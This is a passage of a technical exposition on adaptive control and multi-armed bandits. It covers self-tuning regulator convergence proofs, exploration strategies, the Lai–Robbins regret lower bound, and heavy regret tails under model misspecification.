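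2. Apply $u(t) = -\alpha_t\,y(t)$, observe the next output, and return to step 1.

The model wrongly sets $b$ to 1 and leaves out the correlation in the noise. But if $\alpha_t$ converges to some $\alpha$ and the resulting system is stable, the control law is optimal. Least squares makes the fitting errors uncorrelated with $y(t)$. In the limit, the model predicts an output of zero at every step, so the fitting error is $y(t+1)$. Successive outputs are therefore uncorrelated.

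Under the law $u = -\alpha y$, the output obeys $y(t+1) = \lambda\,y(t) + w(t+1) + c\,w(t)$ with $\lambda = a - b\alpha$. Its successive values are uncorrelated only if $\lambda = -c$ or $\lambda = -1/c$. The first solution gives the optimal gain, $\alpha = (a+c)/b$, and the second makes the system unstable. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, the solutions are $\alpha = 3.25$ and $\alpha = 7$. Under the second, each output would be $-2$ times the one before, plus noise. The regulator can therefore settle only at 3.25, which is the optimal gain even though it is a poor estimate of $a$.

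By 1975, engineers had used such regulators on paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker, whose autopilot had run for more than a year. A simple version needed about 30 lines of FORTRAN. However, the argument about the two solutions does not prove that $\alpha_t$ converges.

### Proving that the average cost becomes minimal

In 1981, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines gave a proof for a regulator that uses a gradient rule instead of least squares. Kumar and Praly use the same line of argument for tracking. The argument is easiest to follow for $y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t+1)$ with a target of zero and the stochastic approximation rule from the Becker, Kumar and Wei theorem. As before, $\theta = (a,b)$ is the true parameter vector, $\varphi_t = (y(t), u(t))$ holds the current data, and $r_t$ is one plus the sum of $|\varphi_k|^2$ up to step $t$. Let $e_t = \theta\cdot\varphi_t$ be the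 predictable part of the next output, and let $V_t = |\theta_t - \theta|^2$ be the squared error of the estimate. The aim is to show that the average of $e_t^2$ tends to zero.

1. Since the controller chooses $u(t)$ so that $\theta_t\cdot\varphi_t = 0$, the rule gives, for $0 < \mu < 2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] \le V_t - \mu(2-\mu)\frac{e_t^2}{r_t} + \mu^2\sigma^2\frac{|\varphi_t|^2}{r_t^2}.$$

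2. The last term is the damage done by noise. Its sum over all time is at most $\mu^2\sigma^2$, because $|\varphi_t|^2$ is exactly the amount by which $r_t$ grows at step $t$.
3. $V_t$ cannot fall below zero, so the total of the negative terms must also be finite. By the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, $\sum e_t^2/r_t$ is finite almost surely, and $V_t$ converges.
4. The noise keeps the system moving, so $r_t$ tends to infinity. It follows that $\sum_{t \le N} e_t^2$ is a vanishing fraction of $r_N$ (Kronecker's lemma).
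5. Inputs and outputs can be large only if the noise or the errors $e_t$ are large, so $r_N \le C\,(N + \sum_{t \le N} e_t^2)$ for some constant $C$. By step 4, the sum is eventually below $r_N/(2C)$, which gives $r_N \le 2CN$. The average of $e_t^2$ therefore tends to zero, and the average cost tends to $\sigma^2$.

Step 5 of the proof shows that the system is stable, so stability isn't an assumption. The proof also doesn't require consistent estimates, since $V_t$ may converge to a positive number.

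Each of the usual assumptions is needed for a particular step. The agent must know the order of the system and its delay (how many steps an input takes to affect the output), because otherwise no fixed $\theta$ satisfies $e_t = \theta\cdot\varphi_t$. Step 5 requires the system to be minimum phase, so that small outputs imply bounded inputs. Correlated noise requires a positive-real condition. If the noise is $w(t+1) + c_1 w(t) + \dots + c_s w(t-s+1)$, then $\theta\cdot\varphi_t$ equals $e_t + c_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + c_s e_{t-s}$ instead of $e_t$. The correction in step 1 still points in the right direction on balance if $C(z) = 1 + c_1 z + \dots + c_s z^s$ has a positive real part at every $z = e^{i\omega}$. This always holds when there is only one coefficient and its absolute value is below 1, but it fails for $C(z) = (1 + 0.9z)^2$, whose real part falls to $-0.31$.

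### What the reference signal adds

Kumar and Praly prove that the average tracking error is minimal for any bounded reference trajectory. A sufficiently rich trajectory also makes the estimates consistent. To follow a reference $y^*$ in the system with noise coefficient $c$, the optimal controller uses

$$u(t) = \frac{1}{b}\big[-(a+c)\,y(t) + y^*(t+1) + c\,y^*(t)\big].$$

With a zero reference, $c$ appears only in the sum $a+c$. A constant nonzero reference adds the coefficient $1+c$, and a reference that varies enough makes it possible to distinguish the coefficients 1 and $c$. Kumar and Praly's agent estimates the vector $(a+c,\,b,\,1,\,c)$, although the third entry could have been fixed at 1. The estimates converge to a random multiple of this vector, so the third estimate converges to the multiple itself. Dividing the other limits by it gives $a+c$, $b$ and $c$, and subtracting $c$ from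 $a+c$ gives $a$.

The requirements are milder if a linear model generates the trajectory, for example as a sum of sine waves. The trajectory's order of richness then only has to exceed the number of noise coefficients, regardless of the number of input coefficients. Two sine waves have order 4, which is enough for up to three noise coefficients.

Recent work shows that least squares does not always need a rich reference, but can learn extremely slowly without one. In *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain*, Liu (2026) proves that unmodified ordinary least squares gives stability and optimal tracking for every bounded reference. The proof assumes that the noise is uncorrelated, the system is minimum phase, and the estimate of $b$ is never exactly zero, since the controller divides by it. Kumar had proved a similar result for Gaussian noise,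 but with an unspecified set of exceptions of zero volume, as in Doob's theorem.

Liu also shows that the estimates are strongly consistent if there are at least two parameters, even with a zero reference. Least squares therefore doesn't need the outside excitation that Ren had concluded was necessary for convergence to the true parameters. Small errors in the control law provide excitation instead, but they fade so quickly that the information about the common scale of $a$ and $b$ grows only like $\log n$. In the system with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, Liu's limit law implies that after a million steps the ratio $a/b$ typically has an error of about 0.1%, while the scale has an error of about 27%. Reducing the error in the scale to 10% would take about $10^{43}$ steps. With a nonzero constant reference, both errors shrink at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$.

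With a single parameter, learning can stop altogether. If the system is $y(t+1) = b\,u(t) + w(t+1)$ and the target is zero, the agent always chooses $u = 0$ and never changes its first guess of $b$, but its tracking is still optimal.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear models, including neural networks. The regulator fits the model by approximate least squares and uses the fitted model to choose its actions. The average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, even without excitation or identifiable parameters. The theorem requires the true parameters to lie in a known compact set, and it limits how fast the predictions of different models can diverge as inputs and outputs grow. If they may diverge faster than linearly, there are classes of systems that no feedback can stabilize.

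Li's example of what happens without a bounded set has no noise and a target of zero. In reality, the next output equals the input $u$ unless the current output $y$ is close to zero. Under hypothesis $\theta$, the next output is $u - 2y$ when $y$ equals $\theta$, and $u$ when $y$ is more than 1/4 away from $\theta$. The first output is 1. The agent assumes $\theta = 1$ and applies $u = 2$ to cancel the $-2y$ term, which makes the next output 2. The data now rule out $\theta = 1$ but not $\theta = 2$, so the agent applies $u = 4$, and the output keeps doubling, even though every estimate fits all past data. If the agent may consider only values of $\theta$ between $-10$ and 10, the doubling stops when the output reaches 16. Every allowed $\theta$ is then more than 1/4 away from the output, so the agent applies $u = 0$ and the next output is 0.

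### Ways to keep learning

When suboptimal actions do not produce prediction errors, the agent needs a reason to try actions that look worse. The simplest remedy is persistent excitation, meaning that the data keep varying in every direction by at least a fixed margin. An agent can ensure this by adding random noise of constant size to its inputs. Its estimates then improve at the normal rate and can follow later changes in the system. But the noise permanently worsens performance, so the agent is not self-optimizing. In the linear system with $b = 0.4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, for example, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the output variance by 4%.

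Forced exploration at a decreasing rate avoids this loss. The number of forced trials must grow without bound while their share of all steps tends to zero. If the bandit agent pulls the uncertain arm at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 1,000 forced pulls in a million steps. Their average has a standard error of about 0.015, small enough to detect a difference of 0.1. If the arm's true mean reward is 0.4, these pulls reduce the expected total reward by 100. If the agent instead pulled the arm at powers of two, it would make only 20 forced pulls, and the standard error would be 0.11. Agrawal (1991) combined certainty equivalence with forced exploration for Markov chains and used a bound on the probability of error to set the exploration rate. The method is simple to analyse, but its schedule doesn't depend on which actions still look promising.

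*Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) makes the size of the probing signal depend on the agent's remaining uncertainty. The proof is again by contradiction. If the uncertainty settled above zero, the probing would stay above a fixed level, and the resulting information would reduce the uncertainty further.

In linear quadratic control, exploration also has to begin safely. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) notes that earlier methods with decaying exploration need either an initial controller that stabilizes the system or very accurate initial estimates. Its method instead requires a stable reference system that the controller can imitate while it learns.

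Kumar and Becker's remedy of 1982 is based on the direction of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent's estimate settles at $\theta^*$ and it follows the best policy for $\theta^*$. By closed-loop identification, it receives exactly the average reward that $\theta^*$ predicts. This can't exceed the true optimum, so

$$J^*(\theta^*) \le J^*(\theta),$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable average reward and $\theta$ is the truth. An agent that is too optimistic acts on its error and discovers it, so only pessimistic errors can last. Kumar and Becker therefore favour hypotheses with high reward. In one version, the agent chooses the hypothesis that maximizes the likelihood times $J^*(\theta)^{\alpha(t)}$, where $\alpha(t)$ tends to infinity but $\alpha(t)/t$ tends to zero.

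The example with two hypotheses shows why both conditions matter. The best mean reward is 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the bias multiplies the odds of the first by $1.2^{\alpha(t)}$. The agent avoids the uncertain arm only while failures outnumber successes by more than $0.45\,\alpha(t)$. Because $\alpha(t)$ grows without bound, the agent always returns to the arm, and if the arm's mean reward is 0.6, successes eventually outnumber failures permanently. If the mean reward is 0.4, the lead of failures over successes grows by 0.2 per pull on average, so the agent makes only about $2.25\,\alpha(t)$ pulls by time $t$. With $\alpha(t) = 10\ln t$, the agent pulls the arm about 310 times in a million steps, losing about 31 in total expected reward.

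Mete and colleagues credit this method with introducing the principle now called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Upper confidence bound methods apply the same principle to each action, choosing the one with the highest plausible mean. Borkar's *The Kumar-Becker-Lin scheme revisited* (1990) proves that a variant of the cost bias is almost surely optimal for Markov chains with countably many states, and others have applied the bias to linear quadratic control. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies the argument about pessimistic errors to deep reinforcement learning.

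Optimism directs exploration towards actions that might yield high reward, but the size of the bias is hard to choose. Mete and colleagues' guarantee of logarithmic regret requires a bias coefficient above $|X|^3|U|/(2\,p_{\min}\Delta_{\min})$, where $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. With ten states, two actions, and 0.1 for both $p_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$, the coefficient must exceed 100,000. The agent would also have to know the gap in advance.

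Posterior sampling explores without a schedule or a bias. At each step (or at the start of each episode), the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. After one failure on the uncertain arm, the posterior probability that the arm pays more than 0.5 is 25%, so the agent pulls it again with that probability. After ten failures in a row, the probability is 1/2048, and the agent waits about 2,000 steps on average before the next pull. The probability doesn't change while the agent pulls the other arm, so the agent always tries the uncertain arm again eventually. The method depends on the prior, however, because an agent whose prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability never draws it. In Mete and colleagues' own simulations, their reward-biased method outperformed posterior sampling.

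### How a failed assumption shows

An evaluator can look for incomplete learning in the record of the agent's actions, since it doesn't show in the agent's rewards or predictions. If the agent stops trying some action, its estimate for that action can no longer improve, and the evaluator has to test the action herself.

Violations of the regulator's assumptions are easier to see. If the system is not minimum phase, the output may look perfect while the input grows exponentially. For $y(t+1) = 0.8\,y(t) + u(t) + 2u(t-1) + w(t+1)$, the control law that cancels every predictable term sets $u(t) = -2u(t-1) - 0.8\,y(t)$, so the input roughly doubles in magnitude at every step until the equipment reaches its limits.

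An unexpectedly high cost is harder to interpret. Suppose the input in the original system takes an extra step to affect the output, so that $y(t+1) = 0.8\,y(t) + 0.4\,u(t-1) + w(t+1)$. The controller can no longer cancel the effect of the latest noise, so the lowest possible output variance is $1.64\sigma^2$. Under optimal control, successive outputs have a correlation of 0.49, but outputs two or more steps apart should be uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the controller is failing to cancel a predictable part of the output.

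If the positive-real condition fails, the correction may push the estimates in the wrong direction. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1987) show that a modified controller remains stable in this case. The controller scales the data by their recent size and keeps the estimates within a fixed distance of a nominal value and the estimated gain away from zero. It is optimal when all the standard assumptions hold, and stays stable when the system differs slightly from one that satisfies them.

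Li obtains a similar result for nonlinear systems. When the model omits a small part of the dynamics, the system remains stable, but the bound on the tracking error includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. So if the cost levels off above the known minimum while inputs and estimates stay bounded, this suggests that the model is incomplete. In that case, the remedy is a better model class, since longer training wouldn't remove this error.

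## Proving that learning costs no more than it must

A regulator that reaches the minimum average cost can still lose more while learning than another method would. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the losses of every admissible method and a proof that the agent's losses match it. The bound depends on which methods count as admissible, as an example from statistics shows.

### An estimator that beats the bound

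Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of an observation $X$ depends on the parameter $\theta$:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln p_\theta(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Under standard smoothness conditions, an unbiased estimator of $\theta$ that uses $n$ independent observations has a variance of at least $1/(n\,I(\theta))$, the Cramér–Rao bound. For a coin with bias $\theta$, the Fisher information per toss, $I(\theta)$, is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 for a fair coin. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, no unbiased estimate can have a standard deviation below 0.05, and the observed share of heads achieves this minimum.

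The bound doesn't cover biased estimators, but statisticians hoped it would still hold for them in the limit. Joseph Hodges found a counterexample. Suppose we have $n$ normal observations with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, so the sample mean attains the bound of $1/n$. Hodges' estimator equals the sample mean when that is at least $n^{-1/4}$ from zero, and equals zero otherwise. If $\theta$ is not zero, the threshold eventually falls far below $|\theta|$, and the estimator becomes as accurate as the sample mean. If $\theta$ is zero, the sample mean is typically about $n^{-1/2}$ from zero, which is far below the threshold for large $n$. The estimator is then exactly right with probability tending to 1, so it beats the bound in the limit.

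The estimator is much worse than the sample mean near zero. With 10,000 observations, the threshold is 0.1. At a true mean of 0.1, the estimator returns zero half the time, and its mean squared error is about 50 times that of the sample mean. With a million observations, its error is about 500 times as large at a true mean of 0.032. The region where the estimator does worse moves towards zero as $n$ grows, so a limit taken at any fixed $\theta$ does not reveal the problem.

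Le Cam proved that an estimator can beat the bound in the limit only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Statisticians also excluded such estimators by considering only regular ones. An estimator is regular if the limiting distribution of its error, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, stays the same when the true parameter moves by $h/\sqrt{n}$. Hodges' estimator is not regular at zero, because it keeps returning zero after the move, so its error depends on $h$. No regular estimator has a limiting variance below $1/I(\theta)$, so an efficient estimator is the best among regular estimators, not among all estimators.

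### Which agents may compete

The bandit counterpart of Hodges' estimator is an agent that always pulls the left lever. If the left lever pays with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.5, the agent's regret is zero. If the probabilities are swapped, its regret grows by 0.1 at every step. A lower bound on regret that covered such agents would be zero in every bandit.

Theorists therefore compare only uniformly good policies, whose expected regret grows more slowly than $T^a$ for every $a > 0$ in every bandit of the class. Like regularity, this condition restricts what a method does in environments other than the true one. It excludes the greedy agent, whose regret grows linearly, and an agent that tries each lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because the forced pulls make its regret grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and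 Stoltz (2016) call the condition classical and well accepted, but "quite strong".

### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of every uniformly good policy grows at least logarithmically, with a specific constant. In their short proof, Garivier and colleagues change the distribution of one lever and compare the agent's behavior before and after. Let $N$ be the number of pulls of the right lever in $T$ steps, and let $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ be the relative entropy between levers that pay with probabilities $p$ and $q$. For example, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.0204$.

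1. Consider an alternative bandit in which the left lever still pays with probability 0.6, but the right one pays with some probability $q > 0.6$. The right lever is now the better one. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for expectations in the true bandit and $\mathbb{E}'$ for those in the alternative.
2. The relative entropy between the two distributions of the agent's complete record is $\mathbb{E}[N]\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5, q)$. Pulls of the left lever add nothing, because that lever is the same in both bandits. The agent's choices add nothing either, because it follows the same rule after the same history.
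3. Summarizing a record cannot increase relative entropy. Take $N/T$, the share of right-hand pulls, as the summary. Then
$$\mathbb{E}[N]\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5, q) \ge \mathrm{kl}\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T}, \frac{\mathbb{E}'[N]}{T}\Big).$$
4. A uniformly good agent rarely pulls the right lever in the true bandit, so $\mathbb{E}[N]/T$ tends to zero. In the alternative it rarely pulls the left one, so for any $\alpha > 0$, $T - \mathbb{E}'[N]$ is eventually below $T^\alpha$. The right-hand side in step 3 is then at least
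$$\Big(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T}\Big)(1-\alpha)\ln T - \ln 2.$$
5. Divide by $\ln T$, let $T$ go to infinity, and then let $\alpha$ go to 0 and $q$ to 0.6. The result is
$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.6)} = \frac{1}{0.0204} \approx 49.$$

The agent has to collect about $\ln T$ nats of evidence against the possibility that the right lever is slightly better than the left. Each pull of the right lever, which is the worse one, supplies 0.0204 nats on average and adds 0.1 to regret, so regret is at least about $4.9\ln T$ asymptotically. At a million steps, this leading term is 68, or 677 pulls of the worse lever.

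The alternative must make the right lever strictly better. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) explains that if the two levers tie, every agent has zero regret, so uniform goodness implies nothing about an agent's pulls. The proof therefore ends with a limit as $q$ approaches 0.6.

When the gap $\Delta$ between the levers is small, the relative entropy is about $I\Delta^2/2$, where $I$ is the Fisher information. For $I = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 0.02. The required number of pulls therefore grows like $1/\Delta^2$, and the regret like $1/\Delta$.

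For more arms and other reward distributions, the bound becomes

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathcal{K}_a},$$

where $R_T$ is the expected regret, $\Delta_a$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm, and $\mathcal{K}_a$ is the smallest relative entropy (strictly, the infimum) from arm $a$'s distribution to an allowed distribution with a higher mean than the best arm. Burnetas and Katehakis extended the result to distributions with several parameters in 1996. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states it with a separate class of distributions for each arm, so it also covers an agent that knows more about some arms than others.

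The bound depends on both the class and the true bandit. If the agent knows in advance that the best success rate is exactly 0.6, no allowed alternative gives the right lever a higher rate, and the bound disappears. Garivier and colleagues cite work in which an agent with such knowledge achieves bounded regret. But logarithmic regret is impossible if the class contains every distribution with a finite mean. Replacing one payout in a million with a prize of 100,000 raises a lever's mean by 0.1, while the relative entropy between the old and new distributions is only a millionth of a nat. Rarer and larger prizes can bring the relative entropy as close to zero as we like for the same rise in the mean. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, therefore assume restrictions such as bounded rewards or a known limit on a moment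 higher than the first.

### Agents that attain the bound

An agent is efficient if its regret divided by $\ln T$ tends to the Lai–Robbins constant in every bandit of the class. Lai and Robbins constructed such agents. The best-known later ones are KL-UCB and posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling.

KL-UCB pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. In the version that Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, describe, the estimate for an arm with average reward $\hat\mu$ after $N$ pulls is the largest $z$ such that

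$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu, z) \le \frac{\ln(1 + t\ln^2 t)}{N}.$$

If a lever has paid out 50 times in 100 pulls, its estimate at step 1,000 is 0.72. If the agent doesn't pull it again, the estimate rises to 0.78 by step one million. The estimate keeps rising while the lever is ignored, so the agent eventually returns to every lever.

This is efficient for two reasons. First, for any given number of pulls, the better lever's estimate is below its true rate of 0.6 with probability at most $1/(1 + t\ln^2 t)$, so such errors add little to expected regret. Second, the worse lever's average settles near 0.5, and its estimate then stays above 0.6 only while $N$ is below the numerator divided by 0.0204. Because the numerator grows like $\ln t$, the agent pulls the worse lever about $49\ln T$ times in the limit. At a million steps, the numerator is 19.1 and $\ln t$ is only 13.8, so the agent makes roughly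 900 such pulls instead of the 677 given by $49\ln T$.

Posterior sampling reaches the same constant in another way. After $N$ pulls of the worse lever, the posterior probability that its rate exceeds 0.6 is roughly $e^{-0.0204N}$, and the agent pulls it with about this probability at each step. If we ignore fluctuations, $N$ grows like $\ln(1 + 0.0204\,t)/0.0204$, which is 486 at a million steps. This is below the 677 given by $49\ln t$, but it does not contradict the bound, because the ratio of the two expressions tends to 1 as $t$ grows.

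The bound also shows why a simple schedule of forced pulls fails. Suppose an agent pulls the lever with the higher average so far, but also tries each lever once around steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the better lever starts badly, the agent may pull it only $1.44\ln T$ times. The probability that this lever's average is still below 0.5 is roughly $e^{-0.0204 \cdot 1.44\ln T} = T^{-0.03}$. In those runs the agent loses 0.1 at almost every step, so its expected regret grows roughly as $T^{0.97}$. More forced pulls would help in this bandit, but no fixed multiple of $\ln T$ is enough for every gap.

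Panda and Agrawal prove that a generalized version of KL-UCB is efficient for a broad class of reward distributions without a simple parametric form, including bounded and some heavy-tailed ones. Its optimistic estimate is the highest mean of any allowed distribution close enough to the observed one, which can take a lot of computation to find. Another version reduces the computation by recalculating the estimates only at exponentially growing intervals, but its constant is slightly too high.

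### When a bad action is informative

In the bandits so far, pulling one arm provides no information about another. If the arms share parameters, the agent can choose where to get its evidence. Graves and Lai gave a general bound in 1997, which *Multimodal Bandits* (2025) applies to arms whose mean rewards have a limited number of peaks. Suppose the agent pulls each suboptimal arm $a$ about $n_a\ln T$ times. The lower bound is the solution to

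$$\min \sum_a n_a\Delta_a \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a n_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu'_a) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every confusing } \nu',$$

where $\nu_a$ is arm $a$'s true distribution and KL is relative entropy. An alternative $\nu'$ is confusing if it leaves the best arm's distribution unchanged but makes another arm better. The agent cannot rule out such an alternative by pulling the arm that it believes to be best. *Clus-UCB* (2025) uses the same method for arms that come in clusters, and notes that Graves and Lai developed it for controlled Markov chains.

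In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) show that the most popular efficient methods can then fail. They study linear bandits, where each action is a vector and its mean reward is its inner product with an unknown vector $\theta$. One example has three actions, $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.99, 0.02)$, with normal noise of variance 1 and $\theta = (1, 0)$. The mean rewards are 1 for $A$, 0 for $B$ and 0.99 for $C$.

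The agent learns the first coordinate of $\theta$ by choosing $A$. It must then rule out that $C$ is better, which it would be if the second coordinate exceeded 0.5. Each choice of $B$ adds 1 to the regret and supplies 1/8 nat of evidence, so the agent needs about $8\ln T$ of them, for a total regret of $8\ln T$. If the agent relied on $C$ instead, the total would be $200\ln T$, because each choice adds only 0.01 to the regret but supplies only 0.00005 nats.

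An optimistic agent chooses $B$ only while $B$ might be the best action, which would require the second coordinate to be at least 1. The agent can rule this out after about $2\ln T$ trials. The rest of the evidence has to come from $C$, and regret grows like $152\ln T$. At a million steps, the leading term of the regret is 2,100 for the optimistic agent and 111 for the efficient one. Moving $C$ closer to $A$ makes the ratio between them as large as we like. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that posterior sampling fails for the same reason, since it almost never draws a hypothesis under which $B$ is best.

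They also give an efficient strategy for these problems. It estimates the gaps in a short warm-up phase, solves the optimization problem using those estimates, and runs the number of trials given by the solution. If the estimates later change too much, it discards all data and switches to an ordinary optimistic method. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive", and their analysis does not establish that it is optimal in finite time. They concede that optimism and posterior sampling come close to the best possible regret in the worst case.

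Later methods perform better on this example. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations in which its algorithms have much lower regret than standard optimism and posterior sampling. One of them performs about as well as information-directed sampling, an efficient method that weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides.

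### Markov decision processes and linear control

In 1997, Burnetas and Katehakis extended the one-arm argument to finite Markov decision processes in which every policy eventually reaches every state. They changed the next-state probabilities of one action in one state, rather than an arm, until that action became optimal there. The lower bound is again logarithmic. Its constant is a sum over suboptimal state-action pairs. Each term is the long-run loss from taking the action once, divided by the smallest change in its next-state probabilities, measured by relative entropy, that would make it optimal. They also constructed a policy that attains the bound.

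In linear control, the best possible regret is logarithmic for some objectives and of order $\sqrt{T}$ for others. Lai proved the logarithmic result for minimum variance control in the 1980s. The system $y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t+1)$ shows where the logarithm comes from. The best law $u = -ky$ makes $a - bk$ zero, and the agent can estimate this coefficient from its ordinary operating data, without ever having to experiment. After $t$ steps, the estimate's squared error is about $1/t$. If the agent corrects $k$ accordingly, it loses about $\sigma^2/t$ at the next step. These losses add up to $\sigma^2\ln T$, which is the lower bound for this system.

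If the objective also penalizes inputs, the agent needs $a$ and $b$ separately, so it must vary its inputs to learn more than $a - bk$. Ignoring constants, random input noise of variance $v$ over $T$ steps adds $vT$ to the objective. The squared error in the direction that $a - bk$ leaves undetermined is then $1/(vT)$, and acting on this error for $T$ steps adds another $1/v$. The sum $vT + 1/v$ is smallest at $v = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. For a million steps this is 2,000. If the noise variance were ten times larger or smaller, the sum would be 10,100.

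Simchowitz and Foster (2020) confirm this rate for the linear quadratic regulator in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret after $T$ time steps grows like $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, where $d_u$ and $d_x$ are the numbers of inputs and state variables. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by 41%. An agent attains this rate by following its current estimates and adding random noise that fades over time. The upper and lower bounds still differ in how they depend on the difficulty of the particular control problem, so nobody has proved efficiency in the strict sense, which requires the constants to match.

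### Rare runs with very large regret

An efficient agent minimizes expected regret, and this leaves room for occasional disasters. Fan and Glynn prove that the disasters are unavoidable. For many continuous reward distributions, including normal ones, every efficient agent has

$$P(R_T > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ between any small positive power of $T$ and a constant fraction of $T$. Here $R_T$ is the regret that results from the agent's choices in a single run, and the approximation holds for the logarithms of both sides.

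The most likely disaster begins with bad luck on the better lever. In the 0.6/0.5 bandit, an agent might run a version of KL-UCB whose numerator is exactly $\ln t$. If the better lever fails on its first 20 pulls, its optimistic estimate stays below 0.5 up to step one million. The agent pulls the worse lever almost all that time and loses nearly 100,000 in reward. The probability of 20 such failures is $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 90 million. Overestimating the worse lever is much less dangerous, because the agent keeps pulling it and soon corrects the error.

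An agent misjudges the best arm for about $T$ steps with probability roughly $T^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa = \ln(1-p_1)/\ln(1-p_2)$ and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of the best and second-best arms. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, $\kappa$ is 1.32, and for 0.51 and 0.5 it is 1.03, close to the exponent of 1 in the $1/x$ law. With normal rewards, $\kappa$ is 1 for any gap, because a few extremely low rewards can make the best arm look worse than any competitor.

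This heavy tail is closely connected to the Lai–Robbins bound. Fan and Glynn give a new proof of the bound by showing that an agent that explores less than an efficient one would misjudge some bandits with a probability that falls more slowly than $1/T$. Its expected regret on those bandits would then grow like a power of $T$, so it would not be uniformly good.

Typical runs do not reveal how large regret can get. For two arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and a gap of 1 between their means, the regret of KL-UCB or posterior sampling after a million steps is centred near 28, with a typical spread of about 10. But rare runs with very large regret dominate the variance, so the standard deviation of regret eventually grows almost like $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

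Small errors in the assumptions make the tail heavier still, and expected regret is then no longer logarithmic. The table shows Fan and Glynn's results for KL-UCB when its design assumes independent normal rewards with variance 1. A tail exponent of $-0.5$ means that the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-0.5}$. The last column gives the power of $T$ at a million steps, ignoring constants.

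| Actual rewards | Tail exponent | Expected regret grows at least about like | At a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | $-1$ | $\ln T$ | 14 |
| Variance 1.1 | $-0.91$ | $T^{0.09}$ | 3.5 |
| Variance 2 | $-0.5$ | $T^{0.5}$ | 1,000 |
| Variance 1, correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards of an arm | $-0.33$ or above | $T^{0.67}$ | 10,000 |

They conclude that even the slightest misspecification can destroy logarithmic regret, but this result concerns the limit. In the second row, with a gap of 1, $T^{0.09}$ overtakes the usual $2\ln T$ only after about $10^{22}$ steps. The effect matters much sooner in the last two rows, and correlated rewards are common in practice. Success-or-failure rewards are also vulnerable to correlation. If the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the next one 70%, the exponent is $-1.34$ for independent rewards. If the best arm succeeds with probability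 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, the exponent rises to $-0.58$, even though the arm's overall success rate is still 80%.

Panda and Agrawal show that the exact $1/x$ law need not hold for broader classes of distributions. If the class contains all bounded distributions, or all distributions with a known bound on a higher moment, the condition behind the law fails, and the tail may be lighter. For rewards with finitely many possible values, they prove an upper bound on the tail that exactly matches the known lower bound.

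### The price of a lighter tail

The simplest repair is to explore more. Fan and Glynn multiply the numerator in KL-UCB's rule by $1 + b$. This changes the tail exponent to $-(1+b)$ or less and multiplies the leading term of the expected regret by $1+b$. With $b = 1$ in the 0.6/0.5 bandit, the leading term at a million steps rises from 68 to 135. The better lever must now fail 40 times in a row to cause the same disaster, which has probability about $10^{-16}$. The change also protects against misspecification. With normal rewards and $b = 1$, expected regret remains logarithmic even if the variance is twice the assumed value.

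No other design achieves this protection with less regret. Fan and Glynn prove that any agent whose probability of linear regret falls at least as fast as $T^{-(1+b)}$ in every bandit of the class has at least $1+b$ times the Lai–Robbins regret. A buyer who cares about rare failures, for example in a clinical trial, may reasonably prefer such an agent to an efficient one.

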